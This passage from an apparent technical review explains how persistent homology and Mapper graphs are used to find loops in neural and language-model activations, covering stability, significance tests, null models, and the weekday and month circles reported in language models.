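where D_X and D_Y are the diagrams. The proof takes one pair at a time. If a bar's birth and death each move by at most c, the bar gains or loses a total length of at most 2c. If a bar disappears, it removes an area equal to its length, which is twice the cost of matching it to the diagonal. In the example, the four costs are 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so W₁ is 0.15, and the area between the curves is exactly 0.30.

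Papers that call Betti curves stable and papers that call them unstable often measure stability differently. *Persistence Curves* (2019) derives a bound for a large family of curves, but for the Betti curve that bound grows with the number of bars, because each bar counts as 1 however short it is and drops to 0 only when its length reaches zero. *Euler Characteristic Curves and Profiles* (2022) analyses Betti curves separately and shows that the area between two of them is stable with respect to the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁. *Euler and Betti curves are stable under Wasserstein deformations of distributions* (2022) calls stability at each individual scale "hopeless" and shows that even the area is unstable under Wasserstein distances Wₚ with p > 1.

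For example, if a diagram has 10,000 bars of length 0.0001, the area under its Betti curve is 1. Of the distances from this diagram to an empty one, only W₁, at 0.5, reflects that area. The bottleneck distance is 0.00005, and the Wasserstein distance with squared costs (W₂) is 0.005.

The stability theorem for point clouds bounds the bottleneck distance but not W₁. If every activation moves by at most 0.01, each bar's endpoints can shift by up to 0.02. With 500 matched pairs of bars, W₁ can reach 10 and the area between the Betti curves can reach 20. In practice many shifts will be smaller, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that similar activations have similar Betti curves.

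A Betti curve also does not record which birth belongs to which death. Bars from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4 give the same curve as bars from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3. *Detecting bifurcations in dynamical systems with CROCKER plots* (2022) gives a similar example of two barcodes with one curve. Ten bars of length 0.1 placed end to end give the same curve as a single bar of length 1. The analyst therefore needs the barcode to tell whether a Betti curve that stays at 1 over a wide range reflects a persistent loop.

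### Correlation matrices and low rank

Betti curves can still be useful when the question concerns their overall shape. Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015) applied them to correlations between neurons in the rat hippocampus in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*. They treated each neuron as a point and added edges between pairs in order from the highest correlation to the lowest. The horizontal axis is the edge density, the fraction of all pairs already joined. The curves depend only on the order of the correlations, so any strictly increasing transformation of the correlations leaves the curves unchanged.

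They first computed the curves for random symmetric matrices of size 88 and for matrices derived from random points in cubes with 5 to 88 dimensions. The curves for the random matrices had high peaks that increased from β1 to β2 to β3. The curves for the matrices from points had much lower peaks, which decreased from β1 to β2 to β3. The triangle inequality helps explain the difference. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart, so triangles tend to fill loops soon after they form.

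The real data came from 88 place cells, neurons that are active when the animal is in a particular location. The areas under their Betti curves were within the range for the geometric matrices and significantly smaller than in 1,000 matrices with shuffled entries (p < 0.001). Eight of nine recordings in an open arena were consistent with the geometric matrices. All five recordings during wheel running and three of four during sleep were also consistent with them, although the animal was not moving through an arena.

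In a further control, Giusti and colleagues simulated neurons using the animal's real path but scrambled the locations to which each neuron responded. The β1 curve still matched those of the geometric matrices, but the β2 and β3 curves no longer did, so β1 alone was not enough to identify geometric structure. A companion paper, *Clique topology of real symmetric matrices* (2015), calls the area under such a curve the total Betti number and uses it to distinguish random from geometric matrices. A low total for β1 may only mean that the neurons share a common input.

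A low-rank matrix can also explain low curves. A symmetric matrix has rank one if the entry for points i and j is x_i x_j, up to an overall sign, so one number per point determines all the entries. In *Betti Curves of Rank One Symmetric Matrices*, Curto, Paik and Rivin (2021) prove theorems that characterise the curves of these matrices, and find similar curves in calcium-imaging data from neurons. If all the x_i are positive, no loops or voids can appear. Whenever i and j are joined, the point with the largest x is joined to both, because its products with them are at least as large. That point is therefore joined to every other point that has an edge, and the triangles and larger simplices containing it fill every hole.

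This case matters for activations because one direction can dominate them. If every activation has a large positive component along the same direction, the matrix of their inner products is close to rank one. Its Betti curves may then be far below those of a shuffled matrix, even if the activations have no interesting geometry. Giusti and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using random matrices that preserve each neuron's expected total correlation. The Betti curves of these matrices resembled those of fully random matrices, so differences in total correlation did not explain the result for place cells.

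*Integral Betti signature confirms the hyperbolic geometry* (2024) uses areas under Betti curves to compare brain, climate and financial networks with flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces. A similar comparison for activations needs to include low-rank matrices among its controls. Without them, the effect of a single common factor may be mistaken for curvature.

### Landscapes, images and barcode statistics

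Other summaries turn a barcode into a vector that a classifier can use. The persistence landscapes in the subsampling studies are built from tent-shaped functions, one over each bar. At any scale, a landscape function changes by at most the bottleneck distance between the diagrams, so adding a thousand very short bars can change it only slightly.

A persistence image places a Gaussian bump at each point of the diagram, usually with more weight for longer bars, and adds up the bumps on a grid of pixels. Many short bars can therefore add up in one place. *Euler Characteristic Tools For Topological Data Analysis* (2023) reports that the total change over all simplices limits how much a persistence image can change, while the largest single change sets the limit for landscapes. An analyst must also choose the grid, the width of the bumps and the weights. A steep weighting reduces the influence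 of short bars.

Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total persistence is spread over the bars. If bar i has length ℓ_i, the entropy is

$$E=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i, \qquad p_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}.$$

Persistent entropy is 0 for a single bar and ln N for N bars of equal length. Studies of language models also use vectors of simple barcode statistics, such as the 41 numbers in Fay and colleagues' study. The table compares several summaries of the five-bar example before and after the short bars are removed, and shows how multiplying every distance by a constant c affects them.

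| Summary | All five bars | Long bar only | Distances multiplied by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bars | 5 | 1 | Unchanged |
| β1 at scale 0.99 | 5 | 1 | Can change |
| Area under the Betti curve | 1.40 | 1.10 | Multiplied by c |
| Longest persistence | 1.10 | 1.10 | Multiplied by c |
| Mean persistence | 0.28 | 1.10 | Multiplied by c |
| Peak of the first landscape function | 0.55 | 0.55 | Multiplied by c |
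| Peak of the second landscape function | 0.05 | 0 | Multiplied by c |
| Persistent entropy | 0.80 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Death divided by birth, longest bar | 3.2 | 3.2 | Unchanged |

Mean persistence almost quadruples even though the only long bar stays the same. A lower mean in one condition may therefore come from extra short bars rather than shorter-lived loops. Entropy does not depend on c, but it changes considerably when short bars appear, so it does not isolate the long bar either.

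Multiplying all distances by a positive constant rescales a Betti curve horizontally without changing its height. A curve plotted against edge density, as in the study by Giusti and colleagues, does not change. A persistence image shifts across its grid unless the analyst also rescales the grid, the widths of the Gaussians and the weights.

### What short bars record

Bubenik and colleagues show that short bars, which are often treated as noise, can contain information about curvature. They sampled points from discs of radius 1 on surfaces with constant curvature K between −2 and 2. The surface is flat when K is 0, spherical when K is positive, and hyperbolic, or saddle-shaped, when K is negative. Each disc is in one piece and has no holes, so all the discs have the same Betti numbers. Any difference between their barcodes must therefore come from geometry rather than topology, as *Topology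 Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) also concludes.

In the plane, three points at distance 1 from each other form the short-lived Čech loop described earlier, with persistence 0.155. The persistence is 0.173 on a sphere with curvature K = 1 and 0.141 on a hyperbolic surface with K = −1. Bubenik and colleagues prove that this persistence increases with K, so its value determines the curvature.

They then estimated K from Vietoris–Rips barcodes of 1,000 points, using averaged summaries of H0 and H1. Their best method had a root mean square error of 0.017, compared with about 1.15 for always guessing 0.

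Some of this accuracy may come from the spacing of the points. A disc of radius 1 has an area of about 3.70 when K is −2 and 2.65 when K is 2. The same number of points is therefore about 18 per cent further apart on the first disc, and measuring nearest-neighbour distances could be enough to detect that. But Bubenik and colleagues also replaced every distance with its rank, which removes differences in overall scale by giving every disc the same set of values. The best error rose to 0.171, which is still far better than guessing. This is good evidence that the barcodes record curvature and not only average spacing.

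Turkeš and colleagues examined curvature in a similar experiment and also tested whether barcodes can identify the number of holes. They sampled 50 clouds of 1,000 points from each of 20 shapes in two or three dimensions, which had 0, 1, 2, 4 or 9 holes. A classifier that received only the ten longest persistences performed well, including on clouds with noise or outliers. They advise against counting all the bars, since even a sphere can produce many short ones. The training and test sets contained different clouds from the same shapes, so the classifier may partly have recognised familiar shapes by the sizes of their holes.

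Turkeš and colleagues' work on convexity uses a different filtration, which adds the points of a shape in order of their distance from a chosen line. If the line crosses both arms of a U, for example, the filtration starts with two separate pieces, which join only when it reaches the bottom. A convex shape stays in one piece whichever line is chosen. They prove that this method can detect convexity in any number of dimensions. The result shows how much a barcode depends on the filtration, but it is not evidence that short Vietoris–Rips bars measure convexity.

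Density affects short bars more directly, because they shrink as points become more crowded, even when the support stays the same. This sensitivity helps a classifier if density, spacing or curvature differs reliably between conditions.

However, mathematical stability does not guarantee a robust classifier. Turkeš (2024), in *Topological Data Analysis*, found that features from persistent homology were not always robust to noise in a classification task. A small shift in the features can move an example across the boundary between two classes, and a theorem about distances between diagrams does not determine how wide the margin is.

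Accurate classification from whole barcodes is therefore weak evidence for a claim about shape. Researchers can retrain the classifier on only the few longest bars, then on only the short ones. If the short bars alone give the same accuracy, the conditions may differ only in local geometry or density. If the longest bars are necessary, the result is more relevant to shape, but the researchers still have to show that bars that long would rarely arise by chance.

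## Testing whether a detected loop is more than chance

A long bar is evidence of a real loop only if data without one would rarely produce a bar that long. Random points in a filled square also produce loops, and one of them has to be the longest. This matters because Athreya and Rosen repeat the usual rule that long bars represent structure, and *Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series* (2024) builds its analysis on the longest bar.

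### Gaps between bars and ratios of death to birth

The relative-gap score of Damrich and colleagues, which measures how far the longest bar exceeds the second longest, has no significance level. When a barcode has few bars, a high score can easily arise by chance. If the lengths of m noise bars followed an exponential distribution, the score would exceed 0.5, meaning the longest bar was more than twice as long as the second longest, with probability 2/(m + 1). This probability is 1 per cent for 200 bars and 18 per cent for 10.

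*On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2022) recommends dividing a loop's death by its birth instead of subtracting birth from death. The ratio is the same for a small loop and an enlarged copy of it. It is also less sensitive to outliers. Because outliers lie far from other points, a loop through them appears late and has a low ratio even if its bar is long. The table shows three bars from an invented H1 barcode of 200.

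| Bar | Birth | Death | Persistence | Death divided by birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.90 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.80 |

Bar B is the longest, but the relative gap is only (0.90 − 0.80)/0.90, or 0.11, so no single loop stands out by length. Bar A clearly has the highest ratio of death to birth. All three bars pass the rule of Damrich and colleagues that death must be at least 1.25 times birth, so that rule doesn't distinguish between them. An analyst has to know which ratios noise produces to judge whether a ratio of 3 is unusual.

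### A universal distribution for noise bars

Bobrowski and Skraba conjecture that the ratios of noise bars follow the same distribution for a very wide range of data, once the analyst transforms them. For loops in a Vietoris–Rips filtration, the transformation and the resulting p-value are

$$\ell=\ln\ln\frac{\text{death}}{\text{birth}}-\overline{L}-0.577,\qquad p=e^{-e^{\ell}},$$

where $\overline{L}$ is the average of ln ln(death/birth) over all bars in the diagram. The conjectured distribution of ℓ is the left-skewed Gumbel distribution. This is the same as saying that the logarithm of the ratio has an exponential distribution, whose mean the analyst estimates from the bars themselves. *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) summarises the conjecture as if the ratios themselves followed the Gumbel distribution, but it applies only to the transformed values.

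Suppose $\overline{L}$ is −2.88 in the example, which corresponds to a mean log ratio of 0.1. The p-values are then 0.000017 for bar A, 0.024 for B and 0.003 for C. Because the analyst tests 200 bars at once, Bobrowski and Skraba apply the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of bars. Bar A remains significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.003, while B rises to the maximum of 1 and C to 0.56. Among 200 noise bars, the largest ratio would typically be about 1.8, the same as bar C's, and about 21 bars would exceed 1.25.

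*Beyond Signal and Noise* (2023), which studies brain and financial networks, describes this test and a simpler one that keeps every bar whose ratio is at least a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. With a cutoff of three standard deviations, about 4 of the 200 noise bars would pass, because the exponential distribution has a longer tail than the normal distribution.

The p-value doesn't change when the analyst squares all the distances. Squaring doubles the logarithm of every ratio, including the average ratio, and the factor of two cancels. The test therefore avoids the problem that squaring causes for a fixed threshold.

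Experiments support the conjecture, but it has not been proved. Bobrowski and Skraba sampled boxes, spheres, a torus, a Klein bottle and other shapes, and used data from random walks, a chaotic system, patches of photographs and a speech recording. All the results fitted the same curve except those from a slightly perturbed grid and a random process whose points repel each other. In both, the points are too evenly spaced to form the dense clusters that produce large ratios.

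Those exceptions are a concern for activations, because noise in many dimensions also makes distances nearly equal. Most of the experiments used data with 2 to 5 dimensions, the photographs had at most 7, and the samples contained 10,000 to a million points. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* draws subsamples of only 160 from 250 activations. Small clouds give few bars for estimating the average. With 10 noise bars, an error of one standard deviation in the estimate could make the p-value of a bar with ratio 3 as high as 1 in 1,500 or as low as 1 in 14 million.

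A larger sample does less to separate real loops from noise when the intrinsic dimension is high. Bobrowski and Skraba cite results that the largest ratio among noise loops grows like ln n/ln ln n, while a real loop's ratio grows like n^(1/d) on a d-dimensional shape. Going from 1,000 to a million points raises the largest noise ratio by a factor of about 1.5. A real loop's ratio rises by a factor of about 32 if d is 2, but only about 2 if d is 10.

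The test can also find a significant loop where the underlying shape has none. Bobrowski and Skraba drew 1,000 points from a flat ring with a strip cut out, leaving a C shape. When the cut was very narrow, the test often found a significant loop, and it reliably rejected the loop only once the cut was about 0.15 wide. The same error could occur if prompts for the early morning were missing from a ring of hours.

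### Confidence bands around the diagonal

*Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (Fasy, Lecci and colleagues, 2013) instead estimates how far the sample's diagram could be from the true one. By the stability theorem, a bound on the Hausdorff distance between the sample and the unknown shape is enough. If this distance is at most c with 95 per cent confidence, any feature with persistence above 4c is significant. The paper's own threshold is 2c because it uses ball radii as scales. Features that fail the test lie in a band along the diagonal of the diagram.

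Their simplest way to find c is to draw many subsamples and measure the Hausdorff distance from each to the full sample. They then set c to twice the value that only 5 per cent of these distances exceed. For 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 and subsamples of 100 points, this gives a c of about 0.48 and a threshold of 1.9. The loop's persistence is about 1.7, so it fails the test even on this clean circle. With subsamples of 200 points, the threshold falls to about 1.0 and the loop passes.

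The guarantee assumes that the points lie exactly on a smooth, closed shape. If the circle lies in 50 dimensions and the points have noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 2 away. Then c is at least 4 and the threshold is at least 16, which is larger than any distance in the cloud, so no loop could be significant. A researcher who uses this band on noisy activations is unlikely to report a false loop, but can't conclude anything from finding no loop.

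Other ways of computing the band have similar problems. Fasy and colleagues also derive c from the lowest density on the shape, but warn that this is "a disaster" if even a small region has low density. Chazal and colleagues give a confidence region whose size shrinks roughly as n^(−1/b), where n is the number of points, and note that b can often be set to the ambient dimension. With 512 coordinates, b would be 512, and going from 1,000 to a million points would shrink the region by little more than 1 per cent.

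Fasy and colleagues' most robust method uses density instead of distances. The analyst estimates a smoothed density from the data and computes a diagram of the regions where it exceeds each possible level. To get the band by bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly draws n points from the data with replacement, re-estimates the density, and records the largest change. The method tolerates noise in the data, and a few outliers barely affect the result. However, the error depends on n·h^D, where h is the width of the smoothing and D is the number of coordinates. With 1,000 points, a width of 0.5 and 50 coordinates, this is about 10^(−12), far too small for a useful estimate, so an analyst would first have to project the activations to a few dimensions. *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (2013) leaves open how to determine the power of such tests, or how often they detect a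 loop that is really there.

### Null models for activations

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by generating artificial datasets without a loop, called null datasets, and running the complete analysis on each. They then compare the longest bar or largest ratio from each null dataset with the same measure from the real data. If r of N null datasets give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/(N + 1). Comparing only the largest value from each dataset also accounts for the number of bars. The result depends on which properties of the activations the null data share.

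| Null data | Properties kept | Explanation ruled out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Number of points and coordinates, total variance | Random variation equal in all directions | Unequal variance, correlations, clusters |
| Gaussian with the data's covariance | Means, variances and correlations | A stretched or flattened cloud with no further structure | Clusters, outliers, sharp edges |
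| Each coordinate shuffled across inputs | The values of every neuron | Large or skewed values in single neurons | Correlations between neurons, clusters |
| Untrained network with the same inputs | Inputs and architecture | A loop inherited from the inputs or created by the architecture | Any structure acquired in training, including clusters |

The isotropic Gaussian is a weak null model because almost any real data differ from it. With 1,000 points in 512 dimensions, the largest distance in such a cloud is only about 1.3 times the smallest, so no loop can have a higher death-to-birth ratio than that. If the activations instead fill a flat disc, with nearly all their variance in two directions, there is no hole, but four neighbouring points that happen to form an empty square already give a ratio of 1.41. This is higher than the ratio of any loop in the isotropic null datasets. A Gaussian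 with the same covariance as the activations also has most of its variance in two directions, and produces similar chance loops.

When there are fewer points than coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix is singular, meaning that it has no variance in some directions. *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* in one analysis adds a small constant to the diagonal to fix this. The constant must stay small because it adds variance in every coordinate, which can add up to substantial noise over thousands of coordinates.

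Shuffling each coordinate independently removes all correlations, so it also turns a flat disc into a cloud that extends in hundreds of directions. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) compares loops and voids in recurrent networks with point clouds shuffled this way. A stricter version shuffles the principal component scores instead of the neurons, which keeps the variance along each component but removes any further dependence between components. The two coordinates of a circle, for example, are uncorrelated, but knowing one almost determines the other, so shuffling them independently fills the hole.

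None of the four null models in the table preserves clusters, so a loop formed by four tight clusters at the corners of a square could look significant under any of them. To check for this, a researcher can keep each cluster's internal variation but draw new centres from a Gaussian. If the resulting datasets often have equally strong loops, the arrangement of the original centres is not unusual.

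A study of living neurons shows how much the result depends on the choice of null. In *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity*, Bodnia, Basart and colleagues (2026) tested for loops in the correlations between neurons in 18 recordings. They compared each recording with 100 shuffled versions that preserved each neuron's total spike count and the total activity in each millisecond, a method similar to the spike shuffling used in grid-cell research. Fourteen of the 18 recordings had significantly more loop structure than their shuffled versions after correction for 18 tests.

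In most of the longer recordings, at most 5 of the 100 shuffled versions contained any loop at all. Bodnia and colleagues explain that the shuffled correlation between two neurons was close to the product of two numbers, one for each neuron, and that correlations with this pattern can't produce loops. Any loop in the original recording would then be significant, even a short-lived one. This is good evidence that firing rates and bursts of collective activity don't explain the loops, but the p-value doesn't measure how strong the loops are.

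The number of null datasets also limits how low the p-value can be. With 100 null datasets, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.01. An analyst who tests 32 layers with five distance measures makes 160 tests, and the Bonferroni correction requires at least 3,199 null datasets for each. Alternatively, the analyst can run all 160 combinations on each null dataset and keep only the strongest result, after putting the combinations on a common scale.

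### Planting a loop of known size

Null models measure how often an analysis finds a loop that isn't there. The opposite check measures how often it finds one that is. The researcher picks two perpendicular directions u and v of length 1 in activation space, assigns each activation x_i a random angle θ_i, and replaces it with

$$x_i' = x_i + R\,(\cos\theta_i\,u+\sin\theta_i\,v).$$

This adds a ring of radius R but keeps the real variation in the background. The researcher then runs the same analysis, including its significance test, and counts a success only if the detected loop passes once through the points in the order of their angles. Without that condition, a loop already present in the activations would count as a success. Repeating this with new angles for several values of R shows how large a ring must be for the analysis to detect it. If the analysis finds the ring in 160 of 200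 runs, its estimated power at that radius is 80 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

If u and v lie along the leading principal components, the existing variation pushes points into the ring's hole. Two random directions in a wide layer usually contain much less variance, so the ring is easier to find there. Testing both kinds of direction gives a more realistic range. A ring is also easiest to find when points cover it evenly, so a researcher who expects few early-morning prompts should draw correspondingly few angles from that part of the ring.

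Damrich and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on noisy circles, with an artificial background. With Euclidean distance, the loop vanished when the total noise variance was about twice the squared radius, at which point the ring accounts for a third of the total variance. If the same limit held for activations, Euclidean persistent homology would miss any ring that explains less than a third of a layer's variance, unless the analyst first reduced the dimension or used another distance. Bobrowski and Skraba ran a similar check on their own test, using 1,000 points from flat rings of outer radius 1. In the examples they show, the loop was significant at an inner radius of 0.4 but not at 0.2.

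### Which inputs lie on the loop

A significant loop may still be unrelated to the variable a researcher has in mind. A representative cycle gives the inputs along one route around the loop. The loop probably relates to time if those inputs are prompts about successive hours, but probably not if they alternate between long and short prompts. Many routes go around the same loop, so checking the general order of the inputs is safer than interpreting a single prompt.

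If the items have a known cyclic order, we can calculate the probability that a loop would match it by chance. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random arrangement would be in calendar order with probability 1/360. For twelve months, the probability is about 1 in 20 million. Gardinazzi and colleagues could apply this check to their loop among 12 prompts about months.

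Circular coordinates use all the points instead of one route. They assign each activation an angle, using persistent cohomology, a dual version of persistent homology with the same barcode. For a chosen bar, the software provides a number α_ij for each edge from i to j. These numbers add up to zero around every filled triangle but not around the loop. In its simplest form, the construction by de Silva and co-workers, which *CANNs* (2026) uses in a toolkit for models of neural circuits, then finds a value f_i for each point that minimises

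$$\sum_{\text{edges } ij}\left(f_j-f_i-\alpha_{ij}\right)^2.$$

The angle of point i is 360 degrees times the fractional part of f_i. For the square with corners A, B, C and D, suppose α is −1 on the step from D to A and 0 on the other three sides. The best values of f are then 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, which give the corners angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

The researcher can plot these angles against the hour, month or other variable, allowing for any rotation or reversal. Shuffling the labels shows how close a match would arise by chance. Fitting the rotation on half the prompts and testing it on the other half avoids overfitting. But the method assigns angles even when the loop is false, and *Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series* notes that isolated points receive arbitrary angles. A smooth colour pattern around a plot therefore cannot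 replace the earlier tests.

*Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) automates the comparison for a list of candidate variables. It identifies loops that none of the candidates explains, as well as candidates that never go all the way around, such as an angle that rises from 0 to 180 degrees and returns the same way. The method still requires a clear loop in the diagram, and the paper leaves very noisy loops to future work.

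### The weekday and month circles

The best-known circles in language models come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into sums of a few learned directions, rather than with persistent homology. They grouped similar directions into clusters, reconstructed the activations from each cluster, and plotted the principal components. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days and months appeared around circles in calendar order, usually in the second and third components.

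Engels and colleagues inspected the plots by eye and showed the components with the clearest circles, so there was some selection. But if the points were placed at random, the best of four planes would show the seven days in calendar order only about 1 per cent of the time, and the twelve months about once in 5 million. Engels and colleagues also computed two statistics for 1,000 clusters in GPT-2. One measures how far a two-dimensional feature is from splitting into independent coordinates; shuffling principal component scores removes this dependence. The other measures how many points fall in a narrow band across the feature. On a combined ranking, the cluster for days came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th.

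To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a clear circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

They then intervened on the activation of the day in the question. A linear probe fitted to the first five principal components mapped each day to a position on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and measured how much the model's preference shifted toward the answer for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation.

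The probe alone would be weak evidence because, with five adjustable numbers for each coordinate and only seven days to place, it could arrange many sets of points roughly in a circle. The intervention is much stronger evidence because it works only if the new position changes the model's output. The intervention also worked with the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. That plane was slightly less effective than a probe fitted to layer 8, but it also worked in layer 6, where the same probe had almost no effect.

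Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early" and "very late" shifted a weekday's activation towards the previous and the next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. The times shifted the activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal shift along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

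Gupta and colleagues also looked for activations between the days in nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages. Activations for the same day were scattered widely, typically by 0.65 times the circle's radius. To remove the effect of context, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven separate clusters appeared. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc from one day to the other.

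The model also responded unevenly to steering. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle in layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering in layer 28 gave a smoother response, but that layer is close to the output. They acknowledge that part of the pattern arises because the possible next words include the names of the days, and that other concepts, such as colour, may behave differently. Still, the combined evidence from steering, clock times and web text favours seven separate states over a continuous ring.

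Persistent homology could easily miss the difference between seven clusters and a continuous ring. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1 produce a loop from scale 0.87 to 1.95, a ratio of 2.2, even though no points lie between the clusters. This loop could be significant against a null model that ignores clusters, and its representative cycle would pass through the clusters in calendar order. The loop does reflect the circular arrangement of the clusters, but to claim a continuous ring, a researcher also has to show that the loop's birth scale keeps falling as the sample grows.

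That check can fail when clusters have stray points. If the web-text clusters were Gaussian with a spread of 0.23, about 13 of the roughly 4,700 activations for each day would lie beyond the midpoint to a given neighbouring cluster. These would be enough to bridge the gap and lower the loop's birth scale. A histogram of the circular coordinate would still show seven peaks, because a few stray points hardly affect it.

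## Building a Mapper graph and checking that it is stable

After persistent homology detects a loop, the analyst still has to work out which inputs lie on it. Mapper groups the inputs first and draws the groups as a graph, so every branch or loop comes with a list of inputs. However, Mapper has more settings, and changing them can add or remove the features that analysts report.

### The algorithm on a circle

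To build a Mapper graph, the analyst assigns each point a number with a function called the lens, or filter function, and covers the range of these numbers with overlapping intervals. The analyst then clusters the points whose numbers fall in each interval, using distances in the full space rather than lens values, and connects clusters that share points.

Suppose S intervals of equal length r cover a range of length L, and adjacent intervals overlap by a fraction g of r. Then r = L/(S − (S − 1)g). *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (Loughrey, Orr and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which four intervals with 20 per cent overlap cover the range from 0 to 1, so each is 5/17 long.

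A simple example uses 360 points on a circle of radius 1, one per degree, with height as the lens. Two points belong to the same cluster if a chain of points with steps of at most 0.05 connects them. Three intervals with 25 per cent overlap run from −1 to −0.2, from −0.4 to 0.4, and from 0.2 to 1. The lowest and highest intervals each contain a single arc. The middle interval contains a left arc and a right arc, which are 1.8 apart and so form two clusters. Each side arc shares 12 points with the upper arc and 12 with the lower one, so the four nodes form a ring.

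| Intervals | Overlap | Nodes | Edges | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4 | 4 | Ring |
| 2 | 25% | 2 | 1 | Single segment |
| 3 | None | 4 | 0 | Four separate nodes |
| 10 | 25% | 18 | 18 | Ring |

With two intervals, the upper and lower arcs share points on both sides of the circle. But two nodes can have only one edge between them, so the graph has no loop. If the intervals don't overlap, no point belongs to two clusters and the graph has no edges.

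### How the settings change branches and loops

More intervals show finer detail, but only if there are enough points. With 100 intervals and 25 per cent overlap, each overlap on the circle is less than 0.007 high, while neighbouring points near the middle differ in height by about 0.017. Most overlaps there contain no points, so the ring breaks into pieces.

A larger overlap adds edges. Above 50 per cent, intervals that aren't next to each other also overlap, so three clusters can share a point and form a triangle. These triangles look like small loops in the graph but do not correspond to holes in the data. Loughrey and colleagues built one of their graphs from 25 intervals with 80 per cent overlap, so most points fall in five intervals.

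The clustering threshold can remove real loops or create false branches. In the circle example with three intervals, a threshold of 1.85 merges the two side arcs and turns the ring into a chain of three nodes. A threshold that is too low splits sparse regions. Suppose 1,000 points come from a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the lens is the distance from the centre. A point at distance 1 has about 27 others within 0.3 of it, but a point at distance 2.5 has only about 2. At a threshold of 0.3, each inner interval forms one large cluster, but the outermost interval breaks into many small ones. The small clusters that share a point with the neighbouring interval become short branches, although the Gaussian has no branches.

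The lens determines which features can appear in the graph. One common lens is the norm (length) of the activation vector. If a ring of radius R lies in a plane perpendicular to its mean activation c, all its points have the same norm, √(|c|² + R²). With some noise, each interval of norms contains points from all the way around the ring, and these form one cluster if the sample is dense. The graph is then a chain with no loop, however many intervals are used.

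### When the graph approximates the true shape

The Reeb graph is the counterpart of a Mapper graph for a continuous shape. To construct it, one shrinks each connected piece of the set of points with the same lens value to a single point. On the circle, every height except the top and bottom gives two points, so the Reeb graph is a loop.

Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, prove how far a Mapper graph can be from the Reeb graph. In their version, the clusters are the connected pieces that remain in each interval after joining all points within a distance δ. The sampled points X_n must lie exactly on a smooth, bounded shape X, and the lens f may have only finitely many values at which pieces appear, merge or split. The theorem then requires

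$$\delta\le\tfrac14\min(\tau,\rho),\qquad \max_{\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\delta}|f(x)-f(x')|<g\,r,\qquad 4\,d_H(X,X_n)\le\delta.$$

Here τ is the reach of X, ρ is its convexity radius (a similar limit for distances measured within the shape), and d_H is the Hausdorff distance. The first condition stops δ from bridging gaps in the shape. The second prevents joined points from jumping across an overlap, and the third requires a dense sample. If all three hold,

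$$d_B(\text{Reeb graph},\text{Mapper graph})\le r+2\,\omega(\delta),$$

where ω(δ) limits how much the lens can change over a distance δ. For height, or any other projection onto one direction, ω(δ) is δ. The bottleneck distance compares lists of the components, branches and loops in the two graphs, with the range of lens values that each one spans.

The circle with three intervals satisfies the conditions at δ = 0.05, and the bound is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The loop in the Reeb graph spans heights from −1 to 1, so removing it would require a distance of 1. This exceeds the bound, so the Mapper graph must contain a loop. With two intervals, r is about 1.14 and the bound is 1.24, which is too large to guarantee the loop.

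The theorem also gives a rule for choosing the settings. The analyst draws a subset of about n/ln n points (about 145 for a sample of 1,000) and sets δ to the Hausdorff distance between the subset and the full sample. The analyst then picks g between 1/3 and 1/2, divides the largest lens difference between points within δ of each other by g, and sets r slightly above the result. Carrière and colleagues prove that no method of estimating the Reeb graph converges faster than this one in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. For a projection lens, its rate is roughly n^(−1/b), the same as for persistence diagrams, where b is the intrinsic dimension. Using a principal component as the lens adds an error of order 1/√n, which doesn't slow convergence when b is at least 2.

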